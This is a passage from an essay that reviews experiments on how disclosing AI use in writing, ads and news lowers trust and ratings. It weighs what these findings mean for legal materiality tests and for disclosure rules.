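Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust fell even when the disclosure stated that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. People who used AI often reacted the same way.

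In a later experiment in Schilke and Reimann's *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and read a letter from the managing director dismissing a colleague. Half of them also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. Their trust in him averaged 2.38, compared with 2.81 for the others. The gap is 0.46 standard deviations, a little under half the typical spread in people's scores.

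One trust question was whether participants would be comfortable giving the director a critical task without being able to monitor him. No participant had to decide whether to look for another job, so the result is evidence of materiality under *TSC* but much weaker evidence under a but-for test.

### Ratings of stories and news

The largest body of evidence concerns creative writing. For *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants read poems and stories labelled as written by either an AI model or a person. On average the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Giving the AI a name and a face, describing its abilities and changing what the stories were about did not reliably shrink the penalty.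 Readers mainly seemed to find the labelled work less authentic.

In one of these experiments, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories from a magazine competition, presumably written without AI. Readers liked the stories less when the researchers attributed them to an AI model, and by almost exactly the same amount when the researchers attributed them to a person using one. Whether AI generated a story or only assisted affects whether "I wrote this" is true, but because readers penalised both alike, a writer who had only a little help has nearly as much reason not to disclose it as one who had a lot.

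The pattern is similar for news. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes two University of Zurich experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Participants found headlines labeled as AI-generated less believable and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found that labels lowered perceived accuracy, but had limited effects beyond that.

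In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod and Cools (2026) had 40 participants read articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, then decide whether to check the sources and whether to subscribe. Subscriptions fell when a detailed disclosure accompanied an article that relied heavily on AI, yet about two-thirds of the participants preferred detailed disclosures. People can want information that makes them less likely to buy, which is a good reason to think the information is material. However, 40 readers are too few to show how large the effect is.

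### What people pay

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether the penalty extends to money. They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of the novelist Jason Brown and gave it to 654 Americans. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the other half were told that ChatGPT had. Halfway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked participants how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text, to read the ending. A random draw then set the required amount, and only people who had offered at least that much got the ending, so participants had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

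The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents (1.1%), and the time they would work differed by 1.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Abel told The Bowdoin Orient (2026) that the researchers "basically found no difference whatsoever" and that this surprised them.

People also misjudged how much they would pay. About 37% of participants said that they would pay more for human writing. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about the same amount for the ending. Similarly, in one of the experiments in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, the label had no clear effect on whether 864 people would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another piece.

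These results are strong evidence that surveys overstate how much authorship matters, but they don't show that it is immaterial to buyers. The stakes were very small, and participants had already read half the story and presumably wanted to know how it ended. The study may also have been too small to detect a realistic effect. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations would predict offers only about 1.3 cents lower.

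An AI label can matter more before people have started reading or viewing something. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field test in which disclosing AI involvement in advertisements cut the click rate by about 31.5%. People lose nothing by scrolling past an advertisement, but if they abandon a story they never find out what happens. The advertisements were also visual, and a click isn't a purchase. Still, people made these choices outside a laboratory.

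### When readers and writers think disclosure is necessary

The experiments above measured how people react to a label. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (Fang, Wen and Lee, 2026) examines when people think a label is necessary. Each of 727 Americans imagined being either the reader or the writer of an AI-assisted text, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a story, and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. The descriptions varied in how much of the AI's text the writer had used directly, whether the writer could have managed without AI, how closely they had steered it, and how much effort they had put in.

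The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds of a "yes" (the chance of "yes" divided by the chance of "no"), calculated from the coefficients in the study's statistical model.

| How the writer used AI | Readers' odds | Writers' odds |
|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's text with few changes | × 2.6 | × 2.3 |
| Couldn't have produced similar work without AI | × 2.1 | × 1.4 |
| Let the AI take the lead | × 3.5 | × 0.7 |
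| Put in little effort | × 1.1 | × 1.3 |

Heavy reliance on AI generally made disclosure seem more necessary, but a lack of effort made no significant difference. This fits poorly with the idea that people resent AI text mainly because it is lazy. It fits the legal questions better, since a writer who works hard with a chatbot for a week and then pastes in its chapters has still misrepresented who wrote them.

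Readers and writers disagreed most about disclosure when the AI took the lead. Readers became much more likely to want disclosure, while writers became somewhat less likely to think they owed it. The change among writers could be chance, but the difference between the two groups is too large for that. When the AI led and the other three factors were also at their low settings, writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary were about 80% lower than readers'. When the writer steered the AI closely, the gap almost vanished.

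Whether a fact is material depends on the recipient, even if the writer thinks it trivial. The writer's view matters more to scienter. Someone who lets a chatbot write a tutorial and sees no need to mention it may mislead readers without meaning to, at least if nobody has told the writer what readers expect.

Fang and colleagues found no significant difference in whether people wanted disclosure for texts meant for evaluating the writer, for learning and for entertainment. This seems to conflict with the legal cases, because courts and schools treat these settings very differently. But the estimates are imprecise. The odds that people would want disclosure on a tutorial could plausibly be a fifth lower than on a cover letter or twice as high. The researchers also specified that nobody had forbidden AI in any of the settings, which removed one of the main reasons why undisclosed AI use matters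 in a school application. And people can think disclosure is necessary as a courtesy without being willing to reject an applicant for omitting it.

### What a fall in sales would prove

Suppose an online shop sells a $12 AI-written guide to walking in the Scottish Highlands and falsely advertises it as the work of its staff. For a month, the shop randomly shows 10,000 visitors its usual page and 10,000 others the same page with the line "AI wrote this guide" added. 400 people buy the guide from the usual page and 274 from the labelled one. This 31.5% fall matches the one for clicks on advertisements, but nobody has shown that book sales would fall as far.

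The shop deceived its 400 buyers, and about 126 of them, or 31.5%, would not have bought the guide had they known that AI wrote it. The shop's lawyer could point out that 126 is only 1.3% of the 10,000 visitors, but most visitors were never going to buy a guide to the Highlands. The true number of buyers put off could be higher than 126, because the label may also have attracted a few people who like AI, offsetting some of the lost sales. Some of the other 274 buyers may have hesitated before buying anyway, and under *TSC* their hesitation counts too. So 31.5% is roughly a minimum for the share of buyers who care.

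That would be strong evidence for the FTC, which asks whether a claim is likely to affect consumers' choices. It would be weaker evidence for a single buyer who had to prove that she wouldn't have bought the guide if she had known AI wrote it. On these figures alone, the chance that she is one of the 126 is about one in three, so she would need other evidence, such as an email asking the shop who wrote it.

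A court could treat any fall in sales above, say, 10% as material. One problem is that a larger fall can happen by chance. If 1,000 people saw each page, and 40 bought from one and 27 from the other, sales would be about a third lower, but a gap that wide would appear about one time in ten even if the label had no effect. Requiring statistical certainty would favour small sellers, who have too few customers to reach it. The Supreme Court refused to require statistical significance in the case about the drug company Matrixx.

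The percentage of sales lost also depends on the wording of the label. A shop that used the label "AI wrote this guide and a mountaineer walked every route" might lose only 5% of its sales. That wouldn't prove that authorship is immaterial, because the mountaineer's check could reassure buyers who would otherwise worry about an AI-written guide. A small fall in sales of a leaflet on drug doses may also matter more than a large fall in sales of birthday cards.

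The average effect can be irrelevant to a particular buyer. Even if the label had made no difference to sales, the shop would still have materially deceived a customer who had written to say that she buys only guides by people who have walked the routes. The "reasonable person" test needs evidence about typical buyers, and an experiment like the shop's is probably the best available, but a judge still has to decide which buyers count and what they stood to lose.

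### Is the penalty just prejudice?

Readers who mark down a prize-winning story because of a false label aren't responding to the prose. Blind tests also suggest that the penalty isn't about the prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, competed with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors, then judged the passages without knowing who had written them. The writers preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time when the models had only instructions and examples, but preferred the AI passages 62% of the time after the researchers trained the models on an author's complete works. The study's 131 ordinary readers consistently preferred the AI passages. If people like the writing until they learn where it came from, a sceptic can call the penalty a prejudice and ask why the law should protect it.

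Undisclosed AI authorship has an uncomfortable parallel in pen names. Mary Ann Evans published *Adam Bede* in 1859 as George Eliot, and some Victorian readers would surely have rated it lower had they known a woman wrote it. Few people now would call her pen name a fraud on those readers. Materiality alone can't explain why, because the author's sex did matter to them.

Other legal rules usually filter out objectionable preferences. In *Kousisis*, Justice Thomas doubted that a reasonable person would attach importance to a contract term that the Constitution forbids. Anti-discrimination law stops employers from acting on many prejudices, even sincere ones. No comparable rule forbids a preference for human authors, and the reasons people give for it are mostly respectable. Among Abel and Johnson's participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 81% thought it more meaningful and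 64% cared about writers' livelihoods. A court may still refuse to require labels that satisfy such preferences, as one did with Vermont's milk, but that doesn't allow sellers to lie about their products.

The sceptic is right about part of the penalty, because the Zurich researchers found that readers took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had written the entire article. If a reporter used AI only to tighten her sentences, that label misleads readers about her work, so their reaction to it isn't good evidence of how they would react to the truth. A more precise label should help, but Ober's account of the proofreading experiments suggests that it wouldn't remove the penalty.

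### Honest disclosers lose to those who stay silent

If disclosure lowers trust and silence doesn't, a rule that relies on people to disclose their AI use rewards those who don't. But Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when a third party reveals the AI use. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) found that labelling public health messages as AI-generated made them less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. The label preserved the institution's credibility, but when the researchers revealed the AI use afterwards, trust in the source fell substantially.

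Fear of exposure keeps people honest only if exposure is likely. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by disclosing her AI use and 40% if the client found out. She would then lose less trust on average by staying silent, unless the chance of being found out is above one half. In the health experiment, people who never got caught lost nothing, because audiences didn't suspect AI in professional-quality messages.

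Under voluntary labelling, designers who stay silent can undercut those who disclose. This is a serious objection to voluntary labels but a weak one to treating concealment as deceptive, since silence is profitable only because the hidden fact matters to the client. A penalty for false statements about authorship would make silence less profitable and protect honest designers from being undercut. Castellacci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about science. They compare undisclosed AI use to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, and argue that disclosure must be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Schilke and Reimann add that mandatory disclosure needs robust enforcement, or only the people who comply will be worse off.

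Verification is hard because detectors miss most disguised AI text. An unenforceable rule could leave honest designers worse off than no rule. Honest designers are better protected when clients ask directly about AI use and keep the answer in writing, which also makes a later lie easier to prove.

### When AI writing becomes ordinary

The penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as people get used to AI. Schilke and Reimann think disclosure first strikes people as unusual, which then makes them doubt the person's commitment and sincerity. If that is right, people should react less harshly once AI drafting seems normal. But their experiment didn't manipulate these impressions separately, so it can't show which comes first. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* leaves open whether the penalty will fade.

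In early studies of fiction, the penalty for disclosing AI authorship didn't steadily decline. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, first reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect on evaluations of short stories, though it lowered ratings of emotional poems written in the first person. Their later experiments, run from March 2023 to June 2024, repeatedly found a penalty for both stories and poems. The two sets of experiments used different texts and samples, so this doesn't prove that attitudes hardened, but familiarity with ChatGPT evidently hadn't made readers indifferent by mid-2024. Attitudes could also split. Abel and Johnson point out that hand-made goods command a premium over machine-made ones that work just as well. Human prose could become a similar luxury, and a false claim to have written a book without AI would then matter more than it does now.

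The materiality test already allows for changing norms, which would be a problem for a fixed rule about AI. Under *TSC*, materiality depends on what a fact would add to everything else the audience knows. If walkers in 2030 assume that software writes every cheap guidebook, a label saying so would add little, and a court should find its absence immaterial. It should still judge a guide sold in 2026 by what buyers knew and wanted in 2026. The date of the evidence therefore matters. Abel and Johnson recruited their readers in December 2024, when AI models were much weaker writers than they are now, so a court hearing a dispute over a 2026 sale would want a newer experiment.
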